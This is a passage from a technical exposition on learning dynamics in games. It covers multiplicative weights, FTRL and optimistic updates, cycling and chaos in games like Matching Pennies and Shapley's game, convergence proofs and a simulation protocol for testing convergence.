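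when the players draw a and b from their current strategies. C is positive unless player 1's payoff is a number that depends only on a minus a number that depends only on b, in which case each player simply has a best action. In Matching Pennies C = 16x(1 − x)y(1 − y), so a small patch near the centre doubles in area in about 70 rounds with eta = 0.1.

A patch whose volume grows exponentially must also spread out. Cheung and Piliouras conclude that MWU is Lyapunov chaotic, meaning that the distance between two very close starting points doubles within a time of order 1/eta². Small errors in the starting scores therefore grow, which makes long-run play hard to predict even for someone who knows the game and the learning rule. The result also holds for a family of FTRL rules that includes MWU and for networks of zero-sum games.

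The theorem applies only while every probability stays above some fixed positive level, and near the centre of Matching Pennies the separation it measures is just the spiral widening. This behaviour therefore differs from the chaos in the routing games described earlier, where play with a large learning rate jumps around a bounded region indefinitely.

The volume argument also proves the drift, without using an equilibrium. Scaled scores move by at most eta per round, so after t rounds the patch fits in a box whose volume grows only like a power of t. The patch's volume therefore cannot keep growing exponentially, so some starting point in the patch must leave the region where growth is exponential, which means that one of its probabilities falls below the floor. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends this method to show that MWU goes to extremes in almost all zero-sum games, including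 games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors does not satisfy the result's assumptions.

### Why the averages still converge

None of this contradicts the theorem that average play converges in zero-sum games, since the average of a path around a point can be the point itself. In Matching Pennies we can compute it from the scores. In each round the matcher's score for heads gains 4y − 2 on the score for tails. Adding up T rounds gives

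average of y − ½ = (change in the matcher's lead for heads) / (4T)

The opponent's average strategy therefore converges to the even mix if and only if the matcher's lead grows more slowly than T. In continuous time the lead returns to its starting value after every cycle, so the opponent's average strategy over a cycle is exactly ½.

Under MWU the leads grow slowly. When the probabilities in the table get as high as 0.999, the log-odds reach 6.9, a lead of 69 in unscaled scores. At that point, after 1,160 rounds, the averages are within about 0.016 of ½. Average play then has a gap of at most about 0.03, but current play has a gap of at least 0.67 in every round of the circuit.

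This is better than the general guarantee for a constant learning rate, which, as Cheung notes, does not show whether average play converges as T grows. A decreasing or tuned rate is therefore safer in an unfamiliar zero-sum game.

In a harmonic game with three or more players, even time-averaged play may not converge to a Nash equilibrium, and Legacci and colleagues see little hope that it would in general.

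### Signs of cycling in a run

Cycling leaves the gap large for many rounds, as does a long plateau in a potential game, but the two look different and need different remedies.

| What to plot | Cycling | Plateau in a potential game |
|---|---|---|
| Current strategies | swing back and forth, and the swings widen | stand almost still between sudden switches |
| Current gap | oscillates above a floor that does not fall | stays at one level, with short dips |
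| Time between switches | lengthens gradually, from 63 to 166 rounds per circuit in the table | multiplies at each switch |
| Gap of average play | shrinks steadily in zero-sum games and zero-sum networks | shrinks during a stay and grows after a switch |
| Effect of halving eta | circuits take twice as many rounds and widen less each time | stays last about as long as before |

Late in a run, when play is near the boundary, a player may spend dozens of rounds close to a pure strategy and appear to have settled. The observation window should therefore cover several full cycles.

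The test suggested for plateaus, projected gradient ascent from the current strategies, does not help against cycling because in the interior it makes the same moves as Euclidean FTRL and so also spirals outwards. If the equilibrium is known, plotting the weighted energy is a more direct test. In a harmonic game, this energy never falls under plain FTRL with exact payoffs, so a sustained fall means that the game is not harmonic or that the weights are wrong.

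## Testing a game without known structure

Many games have no strict equilibrium and are not potential, zero-sum or harmonic games. Usually no theorem predicts where FTRL ends up in such a game, so the practical approach is to run it and observe the result. In the classic counterexamples even average play fails to converge, so the test should check for this.

### Shapley's game

Fictitious play converges in every two-player game in which one player has only two actions. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that it can fail when both have three. Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues, in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, write the game with these payoffs, player 1's first:

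| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players play each action with equal probability and earn 1 each. In every off-diagonal cell, one player earns 2, and the other earns 1 but could earn 2 by switching. From row 1 and column 2, player 1 gains by moving to row 3, and then player 2 gains by moving to column 1. The switches continue through all six off-diagonal cells and return to the start.

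Fictitious play follows this loop. Let n_c be the number of the T rounds so far in which player 2 chose column c. Row 3 would have earned n_1 + 2n_2 and row 1 would have earned n_2 + 2n_3, so row 3 is ahead by T − 3n_3. Player 1 therefore switches from row 1 to row 3 only when player 2 has chosen column 3 in less than a third of all rounds so far. Every other switch follows the same rule with a different action in place of column 3. The opponent has just played that action for a long run, so it takes an even longer run of another action to bring its share down to a third.

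If play starts at row 1 and column 2, and players switch only when another action is strictly ahead, the stays are as follows.

| Cell (row, column) | Rounds spent there | Last round of the stay |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 9 | 13 |
| (2, 1) | 24 | 37 |
| (2, 3) | 63 | 100 |
| (1, 3) | 162 | 262 |
| (1, 2) | 414 | 676 |
| (3, 2) | 1,056 | 1,732 |

Each stay lasts about 2.55 times as long as the one before, so the averages never settle. The gap of average play is 0.28 after round 262 and still 0.28 after round 676. Together the players earn 3 in every round, more than the 2 they would earn at the equilibrium.

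### MWU in the same game

MWU fails to converge in Shapley's game too. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that its average play also fails to converge when both players use the same learning rate.

1. Compare the largest of the ratios x(a)/y(a) with the smallest. The logarithm of this comparison rises in every round in which the players' strategies differ, and it eventually exceeds any bound.
2. If the averages did converge to the equilibrium, there would come a round in which one player uses some action with probability above 0.999 while the other uses it with probability below 0.001.
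3. From then on the players switch between nearly pure strategies, and each run is at least 1.8 times as long as the one before. The averages therefore cannot converge after all.

The exception is when both players start with the same strategy. Current play then converges to the equilibrium exponentially fast, provided that eta is at most about 0.47. This happens because the players' small deviations from the even mix split into a part they share and a part by which they differ. In continuous time, the shared part shrinks at rate 1/2 and the difference grows at rate 1/2, so volume stays constant, as it does in every game. With eta = 0.1, a difference between the players grows tenfold about every 47 rounds.

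A tester who gives both players the same starting scores would therefore see perfect convergence in a game where almost every other start fails to converge. This exception disappears if players see only the actions their opponents draw, because the noise creates a difference between the players. Daskalakis and colleagues show that average play then drifts away from equilibrium whatever the starting scores.

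### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Shapley's loop is regular, but Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos when two learners played a generalised rock-paper-scissors. In the zero-sum version, they report that the path can be simple or complex depending on where it starts. This fits the constant energy described in the last section. Two players with three actions each have four free probabilities, and constant energy confines the path to a three-dimensional surface, where it can wander without repeating. In Matching Pennies the corresponding surface is a closed curve. In versions that are not zero-sum, Sato and colleagues found chaotic transients, meaning play that looks chaotic for a long time before its behaviour changes.

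*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that when learning is chaotic in zero-sum games, players still earn the value of the game on average, whereas the chaos that large learning rates cause in congestion games leaves players with high regret.

### Randomly drawn games

These examples are hand-picked, so physicists and economists have asked how often learning fails in games with random payoffs. Most of their experiments use a version of MWU that forgets. Scores follow

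y(a) ← (1 − α) · y(a) + v(a; x)

and the strategy is proportional to exp(eta · y(a)) as usual. With α = 0 this is MWU, and with a positive α old payoffs fade. If play comes to rest, the scores equal v/α, so each strategy is proportional to exp((eta/α) · v(a; x)). A player with m actions can then still gain up to (α/eta) · log m by deviating. Convergence in these experiments therefore means coming to rest, which is not always close to a Nash equilibrium.

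Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew the payoffs of two-player games with 50 actions per player from a normal distribution. They varied how quickly players forget (α) and the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 (zero-sum) to 0. Play settled down when the game was close to zero-sum and players forgot quickly, and became chaotic when payoffs were nearly uncorrelated and memory was long. In the most complex runs, players went from using an action often to playing it with probability as low as 10^−72, and back.

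Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the experiment to games with two to five players, using 500 random starts for each setting. In games with more players, the players had to forget faster for play to come to rest. With uncorrelated payoffs and very many actions, play comes to rest only if the ratio of α to eta exceeds √(e(N − 1)), with eta measured in units that adjust for the size of the game. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. By the formula above, a resting point at the threshold can have a gap of up to 0.9 standard deviations of the payoffs for two players with 50 actions.

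When Sanders and colleagues drew positively correlated payoffs, chaos was rare, and players with long memories converged to one of several points, depending on where they started. Ordinary MWU has α = 0, the setting least favourable to convergence in all these experiments.

*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) compared six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, from 100 starts each. Fictitious play and the replicator dynamics are close relatives of FTRL. The replicator dynamics were run in steps of 0.1, so they behave much like MWU with eta = 0.1. Three more rules are versions of the forgetting rule, one with noise and one in which each player anticipates the other's next move. The sixth, a reinforcement rule based on satisfaction with one's own payoffs, is not FTRL.

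A game's best replies can help predict whether learning will fail to converge. If players take turns making best replies to each other's last action, play ends either at a pure equilibrium or in a loop. The game's score is the number of actions per player that belong to loops, divided by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. Shapley's game has a score of 1 because it has one loop through all three actions and no pure equilibrium. In one study, games were grouped by their loops and equilibria, and the score explained more than 75% of the variation between groups in how often each learning rule failed to converge.

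Loops become more common as games grow. The formula that Pangallo and colleagues derive implies that, when payoffs are uncorrelated, 12.5% of games with two actions per player have at least one loop, compared with 24% with three actions and 84% with 30. The average score at 30 actions is 0.70. Loops are also more common in competitive games, where payoffs are negatively correlated. With ten actions and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no loop.

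The score is of little use for judging a single game because it ignores the size of payoffs, and the six rules often differed in which games they could solve. Under the rules without forgetting, the failures resembled Shapley's: one action after another took over, for periods that grew exponentially.

With many players and few actions, some learning rules reach a pure equilibrium in most random games that have one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies such games without ties. In all but a fraction of them that shrinks exponentially with the number of players, a chain of best replies leads from every pure profile that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. In all the games with this property, play reaches a pure equilibrium if each player best-responds to the last round with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats their action.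 The result does not bound how long this takes, and it does not carry over to FTRL, because FTRL players respond to the whole history and old scores can keep them cycling.

### Describing a limit that is not an equilibrium

If play doesn't approach an equilibrium, we can still ask which profiles it keeps visiting. We can draw a graph with one node for each pure profile and an arrow for every switch by which one player gains. A sink component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along arrows, with no arrows leaving the set. Every strict equilibrium is a sink component with one node. In Shapley's game, the six off-diagonal profiles form the only sink component, and the three diagonal profiles lead into it. Matching Pennies with a Pass option has two sink components, one containing only the profile where both players pass and the other containing the four profiles where neither does.

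The graph restricts where continuous-time MWU can settle. Call a closed set of profiles an attractor if it is both stable and attracting, as a strict equilibrium is. Every attractor contains a whole sink component, for two reasons:

- On the line between two pure profiles that differ in one player's action, play moves towards the one that this player prefers. An attractor that contains a pure profile therefore contains every profile that the arrows lead to from there.
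- Every attractor contains a pure profile. Volume preservation rules out an attractor strictly inside the strategy space, so it must touch a face. The same argument applies within that face, then within a smaller one, and so on down to a single profile.

A game with one sink component cannot have two separate attractors, so simulating from more starting points will not reveal a second one. Finding the sink components takes time proportional to the number of arrows, which is at most 900 for two players with ten actions each. But the arrows don't record the size of each gain, so they don't show how large the gap will be or how long play stays at each profile.

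*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes a broader description of a game's outcome. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) explains that a profile is chain recurrent if play starting there can return to it with a few nudges, however small we require them to be. A theorem by Charles Conley implies that play always approaches the set of such profiles. In the coordination game under the replicator dynamics, this set consists of the five profiles where play stands still. In Matching Pennies it is the entire strategy space, so the description is true but uninformative.

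### A bargaining game with its own proof

A game outside the standard classes may still have a feature that settles whether the learning converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Suppose a proposer offers a responder o of K units while the responder chooses s, the smallest offer to accept, with o and s each from 1 to K − 1. If o ≥ s, the proposer keeps K − o and the responder gets o. Otherwise both get nothing.

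Threshold s earns at least as much as threshold s + 1 against any mix of offers, because it also collects offers of exactly s. The lead of s over s + 1 in cumulative payoff therefore never shrinks. Each lead either approaches a finite limit or grows without bound, so the responder's strategy converges under MWU or the Euclidean rule.

The payoff to each offer then converges. Any offer that is worse in the limit falls further behind every round and its probability goes to zero, so the proposer's gain from deviating goes to zero. The responder's best threshold is always 1. If another threshold keeps positive probability in the limit, its total shortfall against threshold 1 must stay finite, so its shortfall per round goes to zero. The equilibrium gap of current play therefore goes to zero from every start, at any constant learning rate.

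The proof doesn't determine the split. With K = 10, an offer of 5 and a uniform mix over thresholds 1 to 5 form an equilibrium, because an offer of 4 would earn 6 × 4/5 = 4.8, less than the 5 earned by offering 5. The only strict equilibrium is an offer of 1 with a threshold of 1, but players who start close enough to the even split stay close to it.

### A simulation protocol

For a game with no such feature, the earlier checking routine needs some additions.

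1. Store scores, not probabilities. Standard double-precision numbers cannot represent anything below about 5 × 10^−324, so an MWU probability becomes zero once eta times the action's deficit exceeds about 745. In the four-action spiral with eta = 0.5, this happens at the cell worth 5, where the next action trails by 2,000. A program that multiplies probabilities would stay there forever with a gap of 1.

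2. Draw each player's starting scores separately, and add starts near every strict equilibrium and every sink component. If all of n random starts converge, the starts that fail make up less than about 3/n of the total, with 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 starts and 0.6% for 500.

3. Run each start at eta and again at eta/4 for four times as many rounds. The two runs approximate the same continuous path, so a large difference early on points to the step size. Differences that appear only later may come from chaos.

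4. Require the gap to stay below epsilon for the last nine-tenths of the run. A test that looks for switches only in the last fifth would miss the cycle in Shapley's game at about three-quarters of all stopping times, counted on a logarithmic scale, because most stays are long enough to fill the window.

5. Look for unused actions whose probability is growing, however small it is. On a plateau the strategies look frozen, but under MWU the next action's probability grows by a constant factor each round. While payoffs are nearly constant, a program can add many rounds of them to the scores at once and jump to just before the next switch. This reduces the 672,000 rounds at the cell worth 8 to a few steps.

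6. To test for chaos, run a second copy whose starting scores differ by a tiny amount, say 10^−8. In a chaotic game the distance between the two runs grows exponentially until they have nothing in common. In Shapley's game the copies also drift apart, but the difference between their switching times grows only in proportion to the number of rounds played.

The times between switches help to tell the patterns apart:

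| Behaviour | Time between switches |
|---|---|
| Cycle in a zero-sum game | lengthens slowly |
| Cycle of Shapley's kind | grows by a constant factor, such as 2.55 |
| Plateaus in a potential game | grows by a factor that itself grows, and the switches eventually end |
| Chaos | irregular |

A run that looks chaotic can still end at a resting point. Galla and Farmer let runs settle for 150,000 rounds before measuring how fast nearby paths separate, and continued some for a million. They still warn that some runs they counted as not converging might have converged later. Sanders and colleagues classified a run as chaotic if it had neither come to rest nor repeated itself within 500,000 rounds, so their count may also include runs that would have converged later.

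A simulation can prove that play was still far from equilibrium after a given number of rounds, but not that it will stay away. It can prove that play will stay close only when play gets near enough to a strict equilibrium. Suppose an N-player game has payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g is the smallest loss that any player would suffer by leaving a strict equilibrium alone. If every player uses their equilibrium action with probability above 1 − g/(2(N − 1)), that action earns more than every alternative. If players use MWU and see exact expected payoffs, the condition then holds in every later round and play is certain to converge, so the simulation can stop.

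## Adding a forecast so that current play converges

FTRL chooses each strategy from past payoffs but plays it against the opponents' next strategies. In zero-sum games, this one-round delay pushes current play away from equilibrium. Optimistic FTRL compensates by adding a forecast of the next payoffs to the scores. Current play then converges to equilibrium in zero-sum and harmonic games, although this can take extremely long.

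### The optimistic and extragradient rules

Write v_i(x^t) for the vector of payoffs that player i's actions earn against the round-t profile. Optimistic FTRL forecasts that the next payoffs will equal the latest ones and counts them in advance:

x_i^(t+1) = Q_i(y_i^t + v_i(x^t))

The forecast does not enter the stored scores, which still count every payoff vector once. From one round to the next, the input to the choice map therefore changes by

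2v_i(x^t) − v_i(x^(t−1)) = v_i(x^t) + [v_i(x^t) − v_i(x^(t−1))]

With the entropy penalty, adding the forecast gives optimistic MWU, which multiplies the probability of each action a by exp(eta · [2v_i(a; x^t) − v_i(a; x^(t−1))]) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The term in square brackets is the latest payoff plus its latest change, so the rule extrapolates the most recent change in payoffs.

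The extragradient variant computes the forecast instead of guessing it. All players take a trial step to the profile x̂ = Q(y^t + v(x^t)), look up the payoffs there, and add only those to the scores:

y^(t+1) = y^t + v(x̂), x^(t+1) = Q(y^(t+1))

Each update needs payoffs at two profiles. A program that knows the game can compute both, but independent players would have to spend a round playing x̂. Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* that extragradient uses extra information, while optimistic MWU needs only the history of play.

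### Why the forecast lowers the energy

The reason is easiest to see with an idealized rule that can't be implemented. In a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium p, the energy E is a convex function of the scaled scores z. Its gradient at z is x − p, where x is the strategy profile that z produces. As the last sections showed, continuous-time play conserves E because the payoff vector v(x) is orthogonal to x − p.

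Plain FTRL moves from z to z′ = z + eta · v(x). The tangent to E at z is flat in this direction. Because E is convex, it never lies below this tangent, so E(z′) is at least E(z).

The ideal rule, called an implicit step, moves to z′ = z + eta · v(x′), using the payoffs at the profile x′ it is about to reach. The tangent at the new point z′ is now flat along the step, so E(z) is at least E(z′), and the energy cannot rise. For small eta, the implicit step lowers the energy by about as much as the plain step raises it.

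No player can take an implicit step alone, because x′ depends on what everyone does next. Optimistic and extragradient FTRL approximate the step by estimating v(x′). In May 2026, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, optimistic MWU with a small learning rate lowers the energy every round. The drop is between 1/20 and 5/4 of eta² times the sum of the players' payoff variances. Their proof limits the learning rate to 1/468 for Matching Pennies, but the energy also falls at much higher learning rates.

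### Matching Pennies with a forecast

Near the even mix in Matching Pennies, we can treat the update as linear and compute exactly how much the energy changes per round:

| Rule | Long-run factor per round | eta = 0.1 | eta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MWU | 1 + eta² | 1.010 | 1.25 |
| Implicit step | 1/(1 + eta²) | 0.990 | 0.80 |
| Extragradient MWU | 1 − eta² + eta⁴ | 0.990 | 0.81 |
| Optimistic MWU | (1 + √(1 − 4eta²))/2 | 0.990 | 0.50 |

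The formula for optimistic MWU holds up to eta = 0.5. When eta is above 1/√3 (about 0.58), the forecast overshoots and play moves away from the even mix again.

We now repeat the earlier run with optimistic updates, again starting from heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 with eta = 0.1. The first update has no earlier payoffs to compare with, so it counts the first payoff vector twice, which raises the energy from 0.0204 to 0.0212. After that, the energy falls by about 1% per round. The table gives approximate energies and the highest probability of heads in a circuit at each energy.

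| Updates | Plain MWU: energy | Highest probability | Optimistic MWU: energy | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.60 |
| 63 | 0.037 | 0.63 | 0.011 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.0028 | 0.54 |
| 390 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |

Under optimistic MWU, the equilibrium gap drops below 0.01 for good after about 600 rounds. Under plain MWU it never fell below 0.14.

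Play converges much faster with a larger look-ahead. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) analyse an extragradient MWU with a high learning rate for the trial step and a low one for the update. With rates of 1 and 0.1, each round near the centre of Matching Pennies multiplies the energy by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They prove that in zero-sum games the gap shrinks geometrically to a level set by the lower rate, and to zero if the equilibrium is unique and the lower rate is small enough. But their rule does not guarantee low regret against arbitrary opponents, so it is better suited to solving a game by computer than to playing against unknown opponents.

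### What has been proved about current play

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that optimistic MWU converges in two-player zero-sum games. The proof requires a unique equilibrium, players who start from uniform strategies, and a suitable learning rate, which could be exponentially small. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, also assumed a unique equilibrium but allowed the same constant learning rate for all games. They also proved linear convergence, meaning that the distance to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

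Whether current play converges under optimistic multiplicative weights in games with several equilibria was unknown until June 2026, when Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proved convergence for all smooth convex-concave problems. In these problems, one player minimises and the other maximises the same function, which is convex in the first player's strategy and concave in the second's. Every two-player zero-sum game is an example. Play can start at any fully mixed profile, and the learning rate eta can be any constant below 1/(3L), where L bounds how fast payoffs change with the strategies. L is at most half the range of payoffs, so play converges for any eta below 2/3 when payoffs are between 0 and 1, and for any eta below 1/3 in Matching Pennies.

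The proof extends one that Leonid Popov published in 1980 for the Euclidean version of the method. Popov showed that the steps shrink to zero, and that once a Euclidean method stops moving, it must be at a solution. Optimistic MWU can also slow down because it is close to the edge of the strategy space, so Orabona had to rule out the possibility that play keeps coming back close to a profile where some unused action would earn strictly more than the actions in use.

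1. On each visit, the forecast multiplies the probability of that better action by at least some fixed factor above 1.
2. The total size of all forecast steps is finite, so the weight on better actions, added up over all visits, is finite too.
3. This limits how far the energy relative to that profile can rise, and after a late enough visit play never leaves the neighbourhood.
4. The better action's probability then grows by a fixed factor in every round, which must eventually push play out of the neighbourhood. This is a contradiction.

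ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found this argument. Orabona had tried to solve the problem on and off since 2022, and the model also failed when given only the problem. It succeeded after Orabona gave it a document with everything known so far, including an inequality that analysts rarely use because its last term is hard to control.

Harmonic games with more than two players are harder because payoffs are no longer linear in the opponents' strategies. In 2024, Legacci and colleagues showed that optimistic and extragradient FTRL converge in these games, but they did not give a rate. In October 2026, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved a linear rate for both rules. Their theorem covers the entropy and several other steep penalties, but not the Euclidean one. It requires a small constant learning rate and a condition that excludes degenerate equilibria. Polymatrix games always satisfy this condition.

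The theorem also shows that, among the equilibria that satisfy the balance condition of harmonic games, play converges to the one closest to the start in weighted energy. For example, suppose three players in a circle each choose heads or tails. Each wins 1 for matching the previous player and loses 1 for matching the next, with the signs reversed for a mismatch. Any profile in which all three play heads with the same probability is an equilibrium. The three players' gains from playing heads instead of tails always sum to zero, so the sum of their log-odds never changes under MWU, with or without a forecast. If they start with heads probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, optimistic MWU with a small learning rate therefore converges to the equilibrium where everyone plays heads with probability 0.61.

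### A two-action game that converges arbitrarily slowly

None of these theorems gives a number of rounds that works for every game, and for optimistic FTRL no such number exists. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove this with a game in which player 1 pays player 2 the following amount, for a small δ > 0:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
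|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0.5 + δ | 0.5 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, player 1 plays A with probability 1/(1 + δ), and player 2 plays Left with probability slightly below one half. Suppose δ = 0.01 and both players run optimistic MWU with eta = 0.1, starting from even mixes. The round numbers below are estimates from the continuous-time path, which optimistic MWU follows closely here.

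At first Right earns more than Left, so player 2 moves to Right. This lowers player 1's payoff from B, so player 1 moves to A. After about 115 rounds, player 1 almost always plays A, player 2 plays Left with probability about 0.07, and the gap has fallen below 0.01.

Left is now better for player 2, but by at most δ per round, so erasing Right's accumulated lead takes about 2,600 rounds. During those rounds A is better for player 1, and its lead over B keeps growing.

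By about round 2,735, player 2 has reached the equilibrium mix. Player 1 should now start to use B a little, but A's lead is so large that B's probability is about e^(−72). Player 2 therefore keeps moving towards Left, and the gap climbs to about 0.44 near round 5,300. Player 1 reacts only then. Play continues in smaller and smaller loops and converges.

If a tester stops this run anywhere between rounds 1,150 and 2,770, the gap will have been below 0.01 for the last nine-tenths of the run, which is enough to pass the test in the simulation protocol. But the probability of Left keeps growing, which is a warning sign. At first it grows by about 0.1% of its value per round.

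Cai and colleagues show that the delay grows in proportion to 1/δ, while the later gap stays above a constant that does not depend on δ. For any fixed number of rounds, some two-by-two game therefore has a large gap at a later round. The result holds for the entropy, Euclidean and logarithmic penalties, for the Tsallis family, which includes −√q, and for larger games built by duplicating actions. It rules out any bound on the last iterate that depends only on the number of actions and rounds and shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

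The cause is FTRL's memory of old payoffs, which also produces the long delays in potential games. A forecast adds only one payoff vector, which is too small to offset a lead built up over hundreds of rounds. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the problem because it steps from the current strategies and stores no scores. Its last iterate has a gap of order 1/√T in every two-player zero-sum game, with constants that depend only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. In the game above, it reaches a gap of about 0.01 within a few dozen rounds and then stays near or below that level, because player 1 starts using B as soon as B becomes the better action.

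Cai and colleagues prove their result for constant learning rates. They conjecture that decreasing rates do not help, because players who learn more slowly stay trapped for longer. In their experiment with an adaptive rate, the loops were smaller but each took more rounds.

### How the rate depends on the equilibrium

In the game above, the energy falls slowly because player 1's strategy is almost pure, which leaves almost no variance in their payoff. Lazarsfeld and colleagues bound the energy for zero-sum games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. Let δ now be the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any action. Their bound shrinks like exp(−c · t), where c contains a factor that is exponentially small in 1/δ. They also construct games in which the energy falls no faster than a factor of exp(−40 · eta² · e^(−1/δ)) per round, so the exponential dependence is unavoidable.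 The quantity e^(1/δ) is about 150 for δ = 0.2, about 22,000 for δ = 0.1 and about 485 million for δ = 0.05.

Convergence can also be slow when the equilibrium is an even mix. If a change in one player's strategy barely changes the other's payoffs, the players get only a weak signal about how to adjust. Multiplying all payoffs in Matching Pennies by 0.01 has this effect, though multiplying eta by 100 cancels it. In a larger game, payoffs can respond strongly to some strategy changes and weakly to others, and then no single learning rate suits both.

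### If an epsilon-equilibrium is enough

Strategies can be far from the equilibrium and still have a small equilibrium gap. Around round 1,000 of the run above, the gap is below 0.01 even though player 2 plays Left with probability about 0.15 instead of the equilibrium value of 0.495.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the two measures can differ greatly. For any number of rounds T, there is a two-by-two zero-sum game in which optimistic MWU, started from even mixes, keeps a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at least 1/9 from the equilibrium in all T rounds. No convergence rate for the divergence can therefore hold across all games, even for the best iterate. But in every two-by-two zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the smallest gap in T rounds from even mixes is at most of order T^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, this bound guarantees a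 gap of 0.01 within 10,000 rounds, compared with 10^12 under the earlier bound of T^(−1/6). Lazarsfeld and colleagues conjecture the same rate for larger games.

Someone who needs only an epsilon-equilibrium of a zero-sum game should therefore compute the gap in every round and freeze the strategies as soon as it is small enough. This is easy with two players because their current payoffs cancel, so the sum of their possible gains equals the sum of their best-reply payoffs. Each player only has to announce its own best-reply payoff. With a tolerance of 0.01, the run above would stop after about 115 rounds.

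If the players must keep learning, a guarantee about the best iterate doesn't help, because the gap can grow again afterward. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent then has the safer guarantee. A program that only needs to output strategies can use the average strategies of optimistic FTRL, whose gap shrinks like 1/T whatever the equilibrium is.

### General two-player games

The forecast works in zero-sum games because it only has to cancel an outward drift of order eta² per round. In Shapley's game and at the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, the continuous-time flow pushes play away from equilibrium by an amount of order eta per round. With a small learning rate, the forecast cannot cancel this larger drift, so these equilibria still repel almost all nearby play.

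A weaker statement holds in every two-player game. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) prove in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated...* that, for any small enough epsilon, running optimistic mirror descent for a number of rounds polynomial in 1/epsilon either reaches an epsilon-Nash equilibrium in some round or produces a history of play that is a strong coarse correlated equilibrium. In a strong coarse correlated equilibrium, each player would lose a definite amount by committing in advance to any one action.

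The proof starts from a bound on each player's regret:

Reg_i(T) ≤ C/eta + eta · (total squared change in i's payoffs) − (1/(4eta)) · (total squared movement of i's strategy)

1. The penalty must be smooth, like the Euclidean one. Small movement then implies a small gap, so if play never comes near a Nash equilibrium, at least one player must keep moving.
2. The other player must keep moving too. Otherwise the first player would face nearly constant payoffs and earn more and more, which cannot go on forever.
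3. With a learning rate of order epsilon², the negative term outweighs the others, and both players' regrets fall in proportion to T.

This takes on the order of 1/(epsilon⁴ · eta²) rounds, or 1/epsilon⁸ at that learning rate. Ignoring constants, that is 100 million rounds when epsilon = 0.1. In a zero-sum game the sum of the two regrets is never negative, so the second outcome is impossible and play must come near an equilibrium.

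In one of their examples, the only Nash equilibrium gives the players 0.25 and 0.33:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

With the Euclidean penalty and eta = 0.1, the players avoid this equilibrium and cycle through the six cells where one of them earns 1. Over 1,000 rounds they average 0.48 and 0.50, while the best fixed action would have given them only 0.33 and 0.34. Both earn more by cycling than they would at the equilibrium, so failing to converge does not necessarily leave players worse off.

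The dichotomy has gaps that matter in practice. Its first outcome guarantees only one good round, and later play may move away from it. The proof does not cover optimistic MWU because entropy is not smooth. The dichotomy also fails with three players, because a third player whose payoffs do not depend on the others slowly learns their best action and keeps a positive regret whatever the other two do.

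The theorem does not predict which outcome a given game will produce, and early rounds can be a poor guide to it. Anagnostides and colleagues ran the Euclidean version on four benchmark games. The gap fell essentially to zero in Liar's Dice, which is zero-sum, and in Sheriff and Battleship, which are not. In Goofspiel, play seemed to approach a Nash equilibrium for about 600 rounds before the pattern broke down.

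## Perturbing the payoffs to reach an approximate equilibrium

Besides using a forecast to change how players react to payoffs, we can help play converge by changing the payoffs themselves, rewarding each player for randomising. Play can then converge to an equilibrium of the altered game, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game if the reward is small. In zero-sum games, a reward of any size is enough for convergence. In other games, the reward needed for convergence may be too large for the accuracy we want.

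### The altered game

Add to each player's payoff tau times the entropy of that player's mixed strategy:

u_i(x) − tau Σ_a x_i(a) log x_i(a)

Here tau > 0 is the temperature. FTRL already penalises uneven strategies, but it applies the penalty only once, so growing scores eventually outweigh it. The new term is part of every round's payoff, so it accumulates with the rest of the payoff.

In the altered game, action a pays v_i(a; x) − tau log x_i(a), apart from a constant that is the same for all actions. MWU then gives

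log x_i^(t+1)(a) = (1 − eta · tau) log x_i^t(a) + eta · v_i(a; x^t) + constant

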